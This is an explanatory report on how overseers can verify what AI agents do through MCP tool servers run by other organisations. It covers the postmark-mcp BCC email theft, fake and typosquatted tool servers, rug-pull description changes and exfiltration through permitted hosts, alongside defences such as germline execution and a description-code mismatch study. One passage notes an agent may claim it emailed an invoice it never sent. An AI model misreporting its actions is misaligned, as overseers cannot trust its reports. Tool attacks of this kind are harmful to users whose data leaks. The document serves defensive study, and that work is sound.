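# Verifying what AI agents do on systems run by other organisations

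## What an overseer can and cannot see when an agent uses outside systems

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, editing files, placing orders or sending email. The model itself only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that another program carries out. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, recalls that before models had tools, the model suggested a list of steps and a person carried them out one by one. That was slow, but the person saw each step happen. Nobody watches an agent this way, and much of its work happens on other organisations' computers.

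The overseer is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for what it does. A supplier is any outside organisation whose systems carry out part of the agent's action. The overseer can see the request the agent sends and the reply it receives, but everything in between happens on the supplier's machines, and the supplier keeps the logs. To verify the action, the overseer needs evidence of what happened on those machines and needs to know whose account that evidence depends on.

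Suppose a small design firm, the overseer, uses an agent to handle its billing. The agent emails an invoice to a customer through an outside mail service, the supplier, which returns the status "sent". The invoice is probably in the customer's inbox, but the firm can't confirm that from its own records.

### One tool call, step by step

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Its current revision dates from 28 July 2026. In the release announcement, MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

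Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes three components: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application in which the agent runs. It contains clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server, or tool server, is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the overseer's own machine or remotely. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs. This helps privacy, but it also means that the mail service receives the invoice without the agent's reason for sending it. Even a perfect log at the supplier would therefore not show whether the firm wanted the email to go out.

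Model Context Protocol's *Tools* sets out the sequence of messages. For the invoice it runs like this:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The mail service's server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that fixes which values the tool accepts. One of them is `send_email`.
2. The host passes these descriptions to the model. The model picks `send_email` and fills in the customer's address, a subject line and the invoice.
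3. The client sends this as a `tools/call` request with an ID number. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a call at this point, but does not require it.
4. The server acts. It might run its own code, call another company's systems, or do nothing at all.
5. The server returns a result with the same ID. It holds the text "sent", a marker that the request is complete, and usually a flag, `isError`, set to false. The client hands this to the model, and the model tells the firm that the invoice has gone out.

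The specification also recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes, so a firm that does this will have its own record of everything except step 4. For step 4 it has only the result, and the server supplied every value in it. A tool can also publish a schema for its output, and clients should then check each structured result against it. This check catches a garbled reply but not a false "sent", which has the same form as a true one.

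### Who controls the code, the machine and the logs

How much of step 4 an overseer could inspect depends on where the tool runs. Besides local and remote tool servers, an agent can use hosted tools, such as web search or code execution, which the model provider runs on its own systems. The overseer's programmers can also write code that calls a supplier's remote API directly, without using anyone else's tool server.

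| Arrangement | Who controls the code | Whose machine | Who has the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local tool server | Its publisher writes it; the overseer chooses which version to run | The overseer's | The overseer, up to the point where the server calls an outside service |
| Remote tool server | The supplier | The supplier's, or its cloud company's | The supplier |
| Hosted tool | The model provider | The model provider's | The model provider, which decides what to show the overseer |
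| Ordinary remote API | The overseer up to the call, the supplier after it | One on each side | Each side has its own |

An overseer can see most when the server runs locally, though less than the table suggests. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes local servers as programs that users download and run on the same machine as the client, and lists "no visibility" among the risks because users have no insight into which commands are running. In the previous revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the client launches a local server as a subprocess, and the server does not have to write log messages. Because the firm owns the machine, it can freeze the version, confine the program and record its network traffic, but someone has to do this work. A local mail tool also has to contact a mail service to deliver email, and the firm can see no more of what happens after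 that than it could with a remote server.

The overseer also loses control of the version when the server is remote. Model Context Protocol's documentation gives the server of Sentry, an error-tracking company, as an example of a remote server. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes an attack in which a remote server starts returning a changed tool description after the user has approved the old one. The user doesn't install an update, so there is none to notice. An honest supplier can change its code overnight in the same way, usually for good reasons.

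With hosted tools, the overseer has no independent log even of what the model asked for. The provider's systems make the call while producing the model's answer, so no request passes through the overseer's client.

### What "sent" leaves open

The firm cannot be sure from the reply who answered, which code ran, what that code did with the invoice, what happened as a result, or whether the supplier did anything else.

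To show who answered a request, servers should include their name and version in each result. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that these details are "self-reported by the sender and are not verified by the protocol", and that they should not be used for security decisions. An encrypted connection gives better evidence because it shows who controls the domain name. However, that identifies only the operator of the endpoint that receives the request, and a different company may do the work.

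The version number is weak evidence of which code ran for the same reason. A supplier can change its program and keep sending the old number. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running in a sealed part of a processor, is much stronger evidence, but MCP does not require it.

The mail service needs the customer's address and the invoice to do its job. It could also keep a copy of this data for ten years or pass one to a subcontractor, and its reply would be the same.

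The effect is the change in the world, here an invoice in the customer's inbox. With email, "sent" often means only that the service has accepted the message and put it in a queue. The customer's mail system may reject it a few minutes later, or accept it and file it as spam. Checks on the model's side cannot detect the effect either. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, says that safety filters "cannot see the downstream consequences of a tool execution". The effect is still the easiest of the five to check by other means, because the firm can ring the customer and ask whether the invoice arrived.

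No such witness exists for anything else the supplier may have done, such as sending a hidden copy of the invoice to a third address. The customer sees one email and has no reason to suspect a second. To rule out hidden actions, the firm would need completeness, meaning a set of records that contains every action that took place. Most records can at best show that the actions they list are genuine, and it is much harder to prove that none are missing.

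### Four ways the answer can go wrong

The most common cause of a wrong answer is probably accidental failure. MCP has two ways to signal an error: a protocol error for a malformed request or an unknown tool, and the `isError` flag for a tool that ran and failed. Both work only if the server detects the problem. Lost replies can also lead to duplicate actions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to resend a request under a new ID if the reply stream breaks off. Suppose the mail service had already queued the invoice when the connection dropped. It handles each request independently, so it would treat the second one as new. Unless the tool has some way to recognise a repeat, such as a field for the invoice number, the customer gets two invoices while the firm's log shows one success.

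Cancelling a request does not help much. Under the transport rules, a client cancels by closing the request's reply stream. The server should then stop work as soon as practical and must send nothing further about the request, so the firm is never told whether the email had already been sent.

A dishonest supplier is a different problem because it has a reason to falsify its replies. It may reply "sent" when it has sent nothing, or send the invoice and keep a copy to sell. Asking it for more detailed replies does very little to help an overseer check what happened.

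An intermediary can tamper with messages between two honest parties. For example, an API router forwards an agent's requests to model providers and can read the traffic in both directions in plain text. It could change the bank account number on the invoice on the way out and leave the "sent" confirmation unchanged on the way back. The firm's log and the mail service's log would then both be accurate but disagree, and someone would have to compare them to discover the change.

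Finally, the agent can misreport what it did, for example by writing "I have emailed the invoice" when it never made the call to send it or the call failed. The platform the agent runs on can also drop or alter log entries. If the firm rents that platform, a supplier keeps even the firm's "own record" of steps 1 to 5.

These four are worth distinguishing because evidence that works against one can be useless against another. If the mail service signs its replies, the firm can detect an intermediary that alters them or an agent that invents them. If the mail service itself lies, the signature won't reveal the lie, but it can later be used to prove that the lie came from the service.

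### Hashes, signatures and logs

Most schemes for checking such actions use the same few cryptographic parts.

A hash is a short string computed from the contents of a file. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string. Changing €4,200 to €4,900 in the invoice produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the firm keeps the hash of invoice 1047 and the customer computes the hash of the attachment that arrived, a match means that nobody altered the file on the way. A hash does not show who made the file or when.

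A digital signature shows who made a statement. The signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it hands out. It computes the signature from the statement's hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the statement, and nobody without the private key can produce one that fits. The mail service could sign "accepted invoice with hash X for delivery at 14:02". The firm could then show this to a court, and the mail service could hardly deny having issued it. A signed record of one tool call like this is called a receipt. The signature proves that the key holder made the statement, but not that the mail service sent the email.

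Signed records can still go missing. A hash chain ties each record to the ones before it, so that removing one leaves a mark. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end:

h₁ = H(record₁), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

If the mail service edits or deletes record 3, h₃ and every later value change. This exposes the change only if someone outside the service has kept one of the original later values. A service that holds the only copy can rebuild the whole chain after an edit, or cut off the last few records, without anyone knowing. An email that never entered the chain leaves no gap, so a hash chain alone cannot show that the records are complete.

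A transparency log addresses the problem of there being only one copy of the record by making the record public. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree so that checking takes little computation. Suppose the log has eight entries and the invoice is entry 3. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. The operator then signs and publishes the root.

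The operator can prove that the invoice is in the log without handing over the other seven entries. To do so, it gives the firm an inclusion proof made up of three values: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The firm hashes its own entry, joins the result with the first value and hashes again, then does the same with the second and third values. If the final hash equals the published root, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one value to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about twenty. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries at the end.

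Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to expose certificates issued for a website without its owner's knowledge. But an operator could still show the firm one root and everyone else another, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive. Like the chain, the log also covers only what someone put into it.

TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses, protects data in transit. When the firm's client connects to the mail service, the service presents a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to a given domain name. The certificate is signed by a certificate authority, a company that browsers and operating systems trust to confirm this. The service then signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it has the matching private key. Both sides derive shared secret keys and use them to encrypt everything that follows in a way that lets them detect any alteration.

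TLS prevents anyone on the network between the two ends from reading or changing the invoice. This protection stops where the connection ends. If it ends at an API router, the router receives the plain text and opens a second connection to the next company. TLS also leaves the firm with no evidence that would convince a sceptical third party. Both ends have the same secret keys once the connection is set up, so the firm could have forged any reply in its own recording.

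### What the July 2026 revision secures

MCP handles some of this and leaves the rest to whoever builds clients and servers. Much depends on whether its specification says "must", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks a recommendation that an implementer can set aside for good reason.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which governs connections to remote servers, does not require the tool server's own address to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, and it only recommends authentication. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) does require HTTPS for every address of the authorization server (the system that issues access permissions). It also requires implementations to follow the communication rules of OAuth 2.1, the web's usual framework for letting one service act on a user's behalf. A commercial mail service will almost certainly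 use HTTPS anyway, but a firm that wants to be sure should check the server's address, because using MCP does not guarantee it.

User authorisation is more developed, though Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes it optional. Where a server uses it, someone at the design firm logs in and approves the access, and the client receives a token to send with every request. The token must name the server it is for, and the server must refuse tokens meant for any other. The mail service can then confirm that the firm has permitted a request, which protects the service against unauthorised callers. But this doesn't help the firm's overseer check what the service does after accepting the request.

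Under the same rules, a tool server that calls another company's API must use a separate token and not pass on the firm's. This is sensible, because forwarded tokens would let callers slip past controls, and the next company's logs could show the wrong source for a request. But the permission that the firm's client can see covers only its connection to the tool server. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, notes that authorisation in such settings often depends on trust relationships across several systems and organisations.

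The biggest change in the revision is that MCP no longer has sessions. Each request carries everything the server needs, and a server that has to remember something between calls issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary value. Akamai, a security company, lists hijacking of protocol-level sessions among the risks that this change reduces or removes. The identifiers become important to an overseer who wants to reconstruct a whole job from single calls. So do the optional trace fields, which let two organisations put the same label on their log entries for a request, though the labels help only if the supplier gives the overseer access to its logs. The maintainers have also deprecated the feature that servers used to send log messages to clients, and suggest OpenTelemetry, a general standard for such records, as one replacement.

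Every request to a remote server must now repeat the message's method and tool name in its HTTP headers, and a server that reads the message must reject the request if the two don't match. This helps overseers directly, because a firm can run a gateway at the edge of its own network and record which tools its agent calls without relying on the agent platform's account. The gateway must decrypt the traffic to read the headers, and any outside intermediary that decrypts it can read them too.

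The supplier's side of the call has nothing comparable. The core format for results has no field for a signature or for evidence of the code that ran. A supplier could attach either as extra metadata, but a client would have no standard way to check it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists "Missing Integrity/Verification Controls" as a separate category of threat. The protocol's maintainers write in a draft of the specification's overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", referring to user consent, data privacy and tool safety.

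Maxim Zavodchik, who directs threat research at Akamai, went further in SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026), saying that critical security boundaries "are now entirely dependent on how developers implement them". Akamai sells protection against this kind of risk, and Zavodchik was judging the release candidate, not the final text. "Entirely" is too strong, because the final text has binding rules on tokens and headers, but it is close to right for the firm's five questions. Even the client's log of its own calls, the one record the overseer could keep without anyone's help, is recommended with a "should" and not required.

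## The postmark-mcp email theft and what a signature on software proves

In September 2025, users of postmark-mcp had their agents' emails secretly copied to the tool's publisher, even though they had the code on their own machines. Postmark-mcp was a local tool server that let agents send email through Postmark, ActiveCampaign's mail delivery service. The first fifteen versions did only that. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the publisher's address in the BCC field of every email.

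Koi, a security company, discovered the change when its scanning software flagged the new version. The publisher was a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile with many ordinary projects. The Hacker News, a security news site, counted 31 other packages from the same account on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Postmark had put its own tool server on GitHub, and the engineer copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Postmark later explained that the name was available because it had not published its server there. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), publishing on npm took only an account and a single command.

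Koi asked the engineer for an explanation and got no answer. The engineer instead deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept forwarding email until somebody removed them.

### Why nothing looked wrong

Suppose the design firm uses version 1.0.16 to send an invoice. The postmark-mcp process on the firm's computer receives an ordinary tool call and turns it into a request to Postmark's API, and the added line inserts a BCC recipient into that request. The request is well formed and carries the firm's valid key, and BCC is an ordinary feature of email, so Postmark sends both copies and reports to the firm that the invoice was sent.

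Every message in this exchange was true. The customer received the invoice and could not see the BCC address. The client's log contained the call exactly as the model wrote it, because the tool server added the extra address after the call had left the client. A signed receipt from the tool server would have recorded the same success. A firewall would have logged a connection to Postmark, the one outside company that a Postmark tool has to contact.

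Postmark had a record of the extra address because it needed the address to deliver the copy. Koi and Postmark both advised users to search their email logs. A firm that compared Postmark's list of recipients with its own log of tool calls would have found the theft on the first email. Postmark was honest and had better evidence than the overseer had on its own machine, but someone had to think of comparing the two.

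### How many people it reached

Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week. It guessed that a fifth of these led to active use, counted each of those as one organisation and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 stolen emails a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* also gives the figure of 300, but as 20% of 15,000 users. A fifth of 15,000 is 3,000, so the 15,000 is almost certainly a slip for 1,500.

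The Hacker News reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total, and that the engineer first uploaded it on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. If these dates are right, the fifteen clean versions covered about two days, which fits poorly with Koi's description of a tool that had become as trusted as developers' morning coffee. Koi's weekly figure would then include nearly all the downloads the package ever had. Some of those downloads were of clean versions, and npm's counter does not separate people from automated systems.

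Dave Ferguson of ReversingLabs, another security company, thought the attack might have been only a test, because the genuine project was not popular, with just two stars on GitHub. Koi names no victim, and the real number of organisations affected could be far below 300, although even one firm's password resets and invoices would be worth stealing.

### Signatures and pins

Software supply chains depend on users checking who published a package, pinning the version they run, and relying on a registry or reviewer to keep bad packages out.

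A publisher's signature would not have stopped the theft. The engineer controlled the account and would have controlled the signing key, so a signature on version 1.0.16 would have been as valid as one on version 1.0.15. A stricter rule, to install a Postmark tool only if Postmark itself had signed it, would have worked. No such package existed on npm, so a firm that followed the rule would have installed no Postmark tool from npm. Semgrep notes that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack.

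That rule protects against impostors, but not against a trusted publisher who ships malicious code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the XZ backdoor of 2024 was hidden in releases signed by one of the software's maintainers. npm's reforms have a similar limit. After a run of attacks in September 2025, GitHub announced two-factor authentication and tighter handling of access tokens for npm. These measures make it harder to break into a publisher's account, but nobody broke into the account that published postmark-mcp.

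Version pinning, which means telling the computer to run one exact version and ignore newer ones, would have protected anyone who had pinned version 1.0.15 or earlier. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, recommends reviewing a package before adopting it, pinning it, and reviewing it again before moving the pin. The second review would have been easy here, because the two versions differed only by a line containing a stranger's email address. But a user who first installed the package on or after 17 September and pinned the current version would have kept running the backdoored version.

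Waiting to install new versions would have helped more. Koi published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the malicious version came out, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, appeared a day later. A firm that waited until each version was two weeks old would have had the warning in time. This works only if someone else examines new versions sooner.

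Pins also cover less than many users assume. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests that James Lagermann ran at Corelight, a network security company. An administrator's workstation there had a tool server pinned to one release. Over five weeks, although nobody changed the configuration, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the third-party packages it needs to work). Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit.

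The cause was the launcher, a program that downloads a package and starts it from a single line of configuration. The server came with a lock file, a list that fixes every dependency by its hash, but the launcher did not use it. Each time the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions of about 60 underlying packages the public Python registry offered at the time. It started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, but the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. A hijacked package may be online for only a few hours, so frequent rebuilds raise the risk of installing one.

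Zorz reports no attack through these changes, but the exposure was large because the servers on that workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Lagermann then looked at 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and Corelight's lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would pull dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or image build. The sample was not random, but it included servers that a careful administrator might well choose.

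Corelight also showed that freezing a server's packages works. It installed five servers once from hash-checked lock files, started them directly and switched off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, each server's list of packages stayed as it was at installation. The drawback is that frozen packages go out of date. When the team froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of these were important for security. Every night, Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities, and he updates any affected server the next morning, but a small design firm is unlikely to do this.

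### Registries and reviewers

npm did not check whether the publisher of postmark-mcp had anything to do with Postmark. Even a crude check of this kind, applied to names that match a known company's product, would have kept the package out. The trick still worked months later. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an npm package from June 2026 that took the plain name of an official database server, which the real one carries with a prefix for its publisher. Its hidden code ran during installation, before anyone had started the server at all.

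Directories made for tool servers may be no stricter. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), written by OX Security, a vendor of supply-chain protection, describes the company's survey of 15,465 servers listed in five registries. OX found that the registries did not review servers before listing them. About 2.3% of the servers' 5,095 different host names no longer led anywhere, and six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for 4 to 12 dollars a year. A buyer would receive the requests of every agent still set up to use the old server. TLS would not prevent this, because the buyer could get a valid certificate for the domain.

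Another 0.45% of the host names, roughly 23, led through consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that people were running public tool servers from personal computers. OX also emphasises the 15.6% hosted outside the United States. A server's location matters for rules on where data may go, but it is weak evidence of whether the server does what it claims.

OX's claim that tool marketplaces have no equivalent of an app store's malware scanner is too broad. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, keeps a catalogue that ties each listed server to an exact version of its source code. Before Docker updates a server to a newer version, AI reviewers read the changes and report risky code, and people make the final decision. Such a review would very probably have caught postmark-mcp, where the only change added a fixed outside address to every email.

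Reviewers do much worse when an attacker tries to avoid detection. Aun and colleagues wrote 52 signed releases with hidden code and tested two common ways of vetting them. After the code was disguised, an automated scan of the text flagged one of the 52. A trial run with decoy data flagged 28, but missed many in which the code stayed inactive until later or until something triggered it. A registry that vets its entries will therefore stop careless thieves more reliably than those who disguise their code or delay its effects.

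Many overseers rely on popularity instead of review, and attackers can fake it. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports an investigation by the security firm Apiiro into servers disguised as helpers for two cryptocurrency exchanges. One of the operation's projects ranked first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might plausibly run. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts, and a bot had made nearly all of the 26,511 recorded code changes. *AgentBaiting*, a report by the security vendor Island, found more than 800 malicious GitHub projects disguised as agent skills or tool servers. These projects appeared over 600 times in public AI registries.

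The fake exchange tools also bypassed the approval prompts that many agents show before a tool call. In Apiiro's test, the malware started when the agent launched the server, before the first call, so refusing every call would not have stopped it. The malware stole data and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers'. Those addresses had received about $49,900, though how much of that was stolen is unproven. Victims downloaded the code directly from GitHub, which package scanners do not check. Advice to use GitHub instead of npm would have protected users from postmark-mcp but led these users to the malware.

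### A signed tool that leaks through a permitted address

All these defences are ways of deciding whether to trust a piece of code. Another approach is to run the code anyway and restrict what it can do. MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source guard that Meta released in May 2026, works inside the operating system and enforces a policy on which files a tool may read, which programs it may start and which outside addresses it may contact.

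Aun and colleagues tested the limits of this with a tool that extracts text from scanned documents, giving it a valid signature and a hidden routine. In a session of six calls, an agent used the tool on personnel, board, finance and public documents. The policy allowed the tool to contact one text-recognition service and allowed that service to see finance documents. The hidden routine kept material from the personnel and board calls in memory and added it to the request when the agent later submitted an invoice.

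MCPGuard let the request through in all three trials under each of its seven configurations, because it checks where a request goes and this one went to a permitted destination. The guard was working as designed, and its stronger configurations blocked a cruder attempt to send data straight to an unlisted address. The signature did not help either, because it covered the hidden routine along with the rest of the package.

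To see how general the gap was, the researchers had a language model write malicious versions of another signed tool, one that reads notes. They kept the 91 that leaked data when nothing blocked them. A list of allowed destinations stopped the 71 that sent data to an attacker's unlisted host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. The 78% success rate depends on the mix of attacks the researchers chose to generate, so it doesn't show how many real attacks such a list would stop. An attacker who knows about the list will send the data to a permitted host.

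### Throwaway copies

The remedy that Aun and colleagues propose, germline execution, assumes that the hidden code will run and gives it nothing to steal. The name comes from biology, where changes that a body acquires during life do not pass into the germ cells. The overseer first attaches labels to data, such as *finance* or *hr*, and gives every destination a clearance, which is a set of labels. Write ℓ(x) for the labels of an item x and c(d) for the clearance of a destination d. The item may go to d only if

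ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

that is, if the clearance includes every label on the item. Suppose a call involves an invoice labelled *finance* and a salary sheet labelled *hr*. The agent may see both, but the outside text-recognition service has clearance only for *finance*. The call then runs as follows:

1. When the overseer installs the tool, the system checks its signature and starts it in a clean process, the germline. The tool loads and prepares itself there, with no network access and no user data.
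2. For each call, a planner reads the labels and clearances, but not the contents, and groups the recipients by what they may see. Here the text-recognition service and the agent need separate groups.
3. The system makes a copy of the clean process for the service. This copy holds the invoice. It gets the salary sheet only as a name with nothing behind it.
4. The copy has no network connection of its own. A trusted program, the broker, sends its request to the service and returns the reply, after which the system destroys the copy.
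5. A second copy, holding both documents, produces the answer for the agent. If it also tries to contact the service, the broker compares its request with the one already sent and never delivers it.

A routine written to slip the salary sheet into the request can do so only in the copy whose requests are never delivered. Tools that need to keep data between calls can store it through the broker, which labels the data and returns it only to copies with the right clearance.

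Step 5 also produces evidence. If the two requests differ, the system can rerun the tool with and without the salary sheet to see whether the sheet caused the difference. Anyone else with the signed release and the same documents can repeat the test. If the system can control any randomness in the tool's behaviour, a positive result proves that the release lets forbidden data influence its requests. The test can prove much more than the signature can, but it works only for calls that need more than one copy. In the comparison with MCPGuard, step 5 produced no evidence because no copy held anything that the hidden routine could add.

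In the main experiment, the researchers ran 51 attack cases three times each under six kinds of protection. They planted random marker strings in the confidential data and counted a leak whenever a marker reached someone without clearance.

| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 |
| The same, with labels on the tool's replies | 108 |
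| Labels, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| Labels and limits, plus a fresh process for every call | 15 |
| One throwaway copy per call, holding all of the call's data | 9 |
| Germline execution | 0 |

Starting the tool afresh for every call removed most of the leaks that the limits had missed, so much of the damage came from tools that kept information between calls. The last nine leaks disappeared only when the system also separated the data within a call. Harmless steps worked under all six arrangements. In 780 calls to four official tool servers, germline execution returned the same output as the unprotected servers, apart from the time shown by a clock tool.

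The added time is small compared with the seconds a language model takes. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which is 2 to 28 times faster than restarting the tool. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds, barely faster than a restart. A typical complete task with a language model took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other protections in that test.

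Zero leaks in 153 runs is less impressive than it looks, because the same team wrote the attacks and the defence, and the test could find only markers in encodings it knew how to read. A mathematical proof carries more of the weight. Aun and colleagues prove that what a destination receives cannot depend on the contents of items it has no clearance for, whatever the tool's code does. The proof needs several assumptions:

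- The copies can communicate only through the broker. Secret signals in the timing of requests fall outside the proof.
- The clean process really contains no user data. The system checks for open channels before making each copy and refuses a tool that fails.
- The operating system's core, the broker, the signature check and the overseer's labels are all correct.
- The function name, the arguments of a call and the names of documents are public. Anything secret has to travel as a labelled item.
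- The system treats a reply from an outside service as if it contained everything that the service has clearance to see.

The assumption about arguments looks hardest to meet with an agent. A model writes the arguments itself, and if it copies a salary into an ordinary text field, the system will treat the salary as public. Someone also has to label the firm's data first.

Germline execution would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp. Postmark has to see the invoice to deliver it, so the copy that serves Postmark would hold the invoice, and the broker would forward its request with the extra recipient. Aun and colleagues exclude harmful commands to a permitted destination from their guarantee and leave them to other controls. For this theft, the control would be a simple check that the recipients in the outgoing request match those in the agent's tool call.

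### When the code is somewhere else

Each of these defences works only if the tool's code is on a machine the overseer controls. Corelight could freeze its five servers because it had the packages. Koi could find one added line because the engineer had to distribute it to every victim. With a remote server, the overseer has no package to pin or scan and no process to copy. The supplier may publish its source code, but the program on its server can be entirely different, as The Hacker News article points out.

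Germline execution keeps one weak measure for remote tools, assuming that any reply may contain everything the tool has clearance to see. In a test with a remote tool that repeated earlier confidential data, this prevented two leaks that ordinary labelling had let through. It also blocked three public posts by an honest remote tool, where ordinary labelling blocked one. The measure governs only what the overseer's agent does with the reply. If the Paris engineer had run postmark-mcp as a remote service, there would have been no version 1.0.16 for Koi to flag. The engineer wouldn't have needed the BCC line, because the service could have saved each email as it arrived, leaving no trace of the copying in Postmark's logs.

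## Whether tools do what their descriptions say: a study of 2,214 servers

Anyone who read postmark-mcp's code could have found the stranger's address, but a model doesn't read a tool's code before using it. It chooses a tool by the name, schema and description that the server sends. MCP has no built-in way to check that the description matches the tool's code.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University in China examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers to find out how often a tool's description doesn't match its code (*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, 2026). A mismatch can be accidental, because developers sometimes change code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature they never build. The model will plan around the wrong description whether the mismatch is accidental or malicious.

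### What counts as a mismatch

Shi and colleagues separate a tool's function, Φ, from its effects on its surroundings, Ψ. Each has a claimed version, which the model can read, and an actual version, which follows from the code. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed)

A tool doesn't match its description if it lacks a feature the description includes or has one the description leaves out. It also doesn't match if it affects its surroundings in ways the description doesn't allow, though it may do less than the description allows. The definition covers seven subtypes, which the study illustrates with variants of a file search tool.

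| Subtype | Description the model reads | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
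| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | Opens the folder to every user of the computer first |
| Undeclared data leak | Search local files by name | Uploads the search term to a remote server as well |

The hidden copy in postmark-mcp belongs in the last row. The ambiguous subtype is the most debatable, because "process local files" is a poor description but not a false one.

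### Asking a model the same question twice

To check thousands of tools, the researchers built a program called DCIChecker, which works on source code without running it:

1. It finds each tool in the code and extracts the description that a model would see.
2. It collects the tool's main function and the functions that this calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of stored passwords.
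3. A direct prompt asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent.
4. A reverse prompt asks the same model whether they are inconsistent.
5. If both answers give the same label, including the same subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise an arbitration prompt shows the model both lines of reasoning and asks for a decision.

Two prompts are necessary because the model tends to give the answer that the question suggests. The researchers tested the prompts on 400 real tools that people had checked by hand. The direct prompt alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The reverse prompt found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false. With arbitration, which 38% of the tools needed, the program found 97.5% of the mismatches, and 96.0% of those it reported were correct.

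The second figure, 97.5%, overstates the share of mismatches that DCIChecker found, because the sample contained 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had cleared, whereas in the full collection cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. Five of the 200 cleared tools did have mismatches. At that rate, the program missed roughly 380 mismatches in the full collection and found closer to 83% of the total. Five cases are few to extrapolate from, but the true rate of mismatches is probably somewhat higher than the published one.

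Ordinary security scanners missed most mismatches between what tools do and what their descriptions say. The researchers created 280 artificial mismatches, 40 of each subtype, and DCIChecker found 263. The closest earlier method, which they rebuilt from its published description, found 112. Agent Scan, a scanner made for agents and MCP servers, found 69, and the general code scanner Semgrep found 12. The two scanners look for dangerous code or hostile instructions, and a tool can contain neither and still not do what its description suggests. DCIChecker did worst on the ambiguous subtype, where it found 26 of 40.

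### One tool in ten, and where they are

DCIChecker flagged mismatches in 1,907 of the 19,200 tools, or 9.93%. It could not check another 2,170 because they had no description. Of the 17,030 it could check, it flagged 11.2%. It flagged at least one tool on 775 servers, 35% of the total.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of the cases. Many of these cases do limited harm, because the agent fails at a task and someone notices. Undeclared effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the cases, or about 470 tools (2.5% of those examined). They matter more to an overseer because the tool's reply can still be correct. One tool was described as converting a local PDF file to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. If the design firm used it on a client's contract, the firm would get the text and never learn that the contract had been uploaded.

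Some overclaims are dangerous too. One tool for placing orders on a cryptocurrency exchange was described as showing a confirmation prompt that required the user's explicit approval, but its code contained no such prompt and placed the order directly. An overseer who relied on that description might well have decided that the agent needed no other check.

An agent with ten tools might seem more likely than not to have a bad one. If each tool had a 9.93% chance of being inconsistent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one among ten would be

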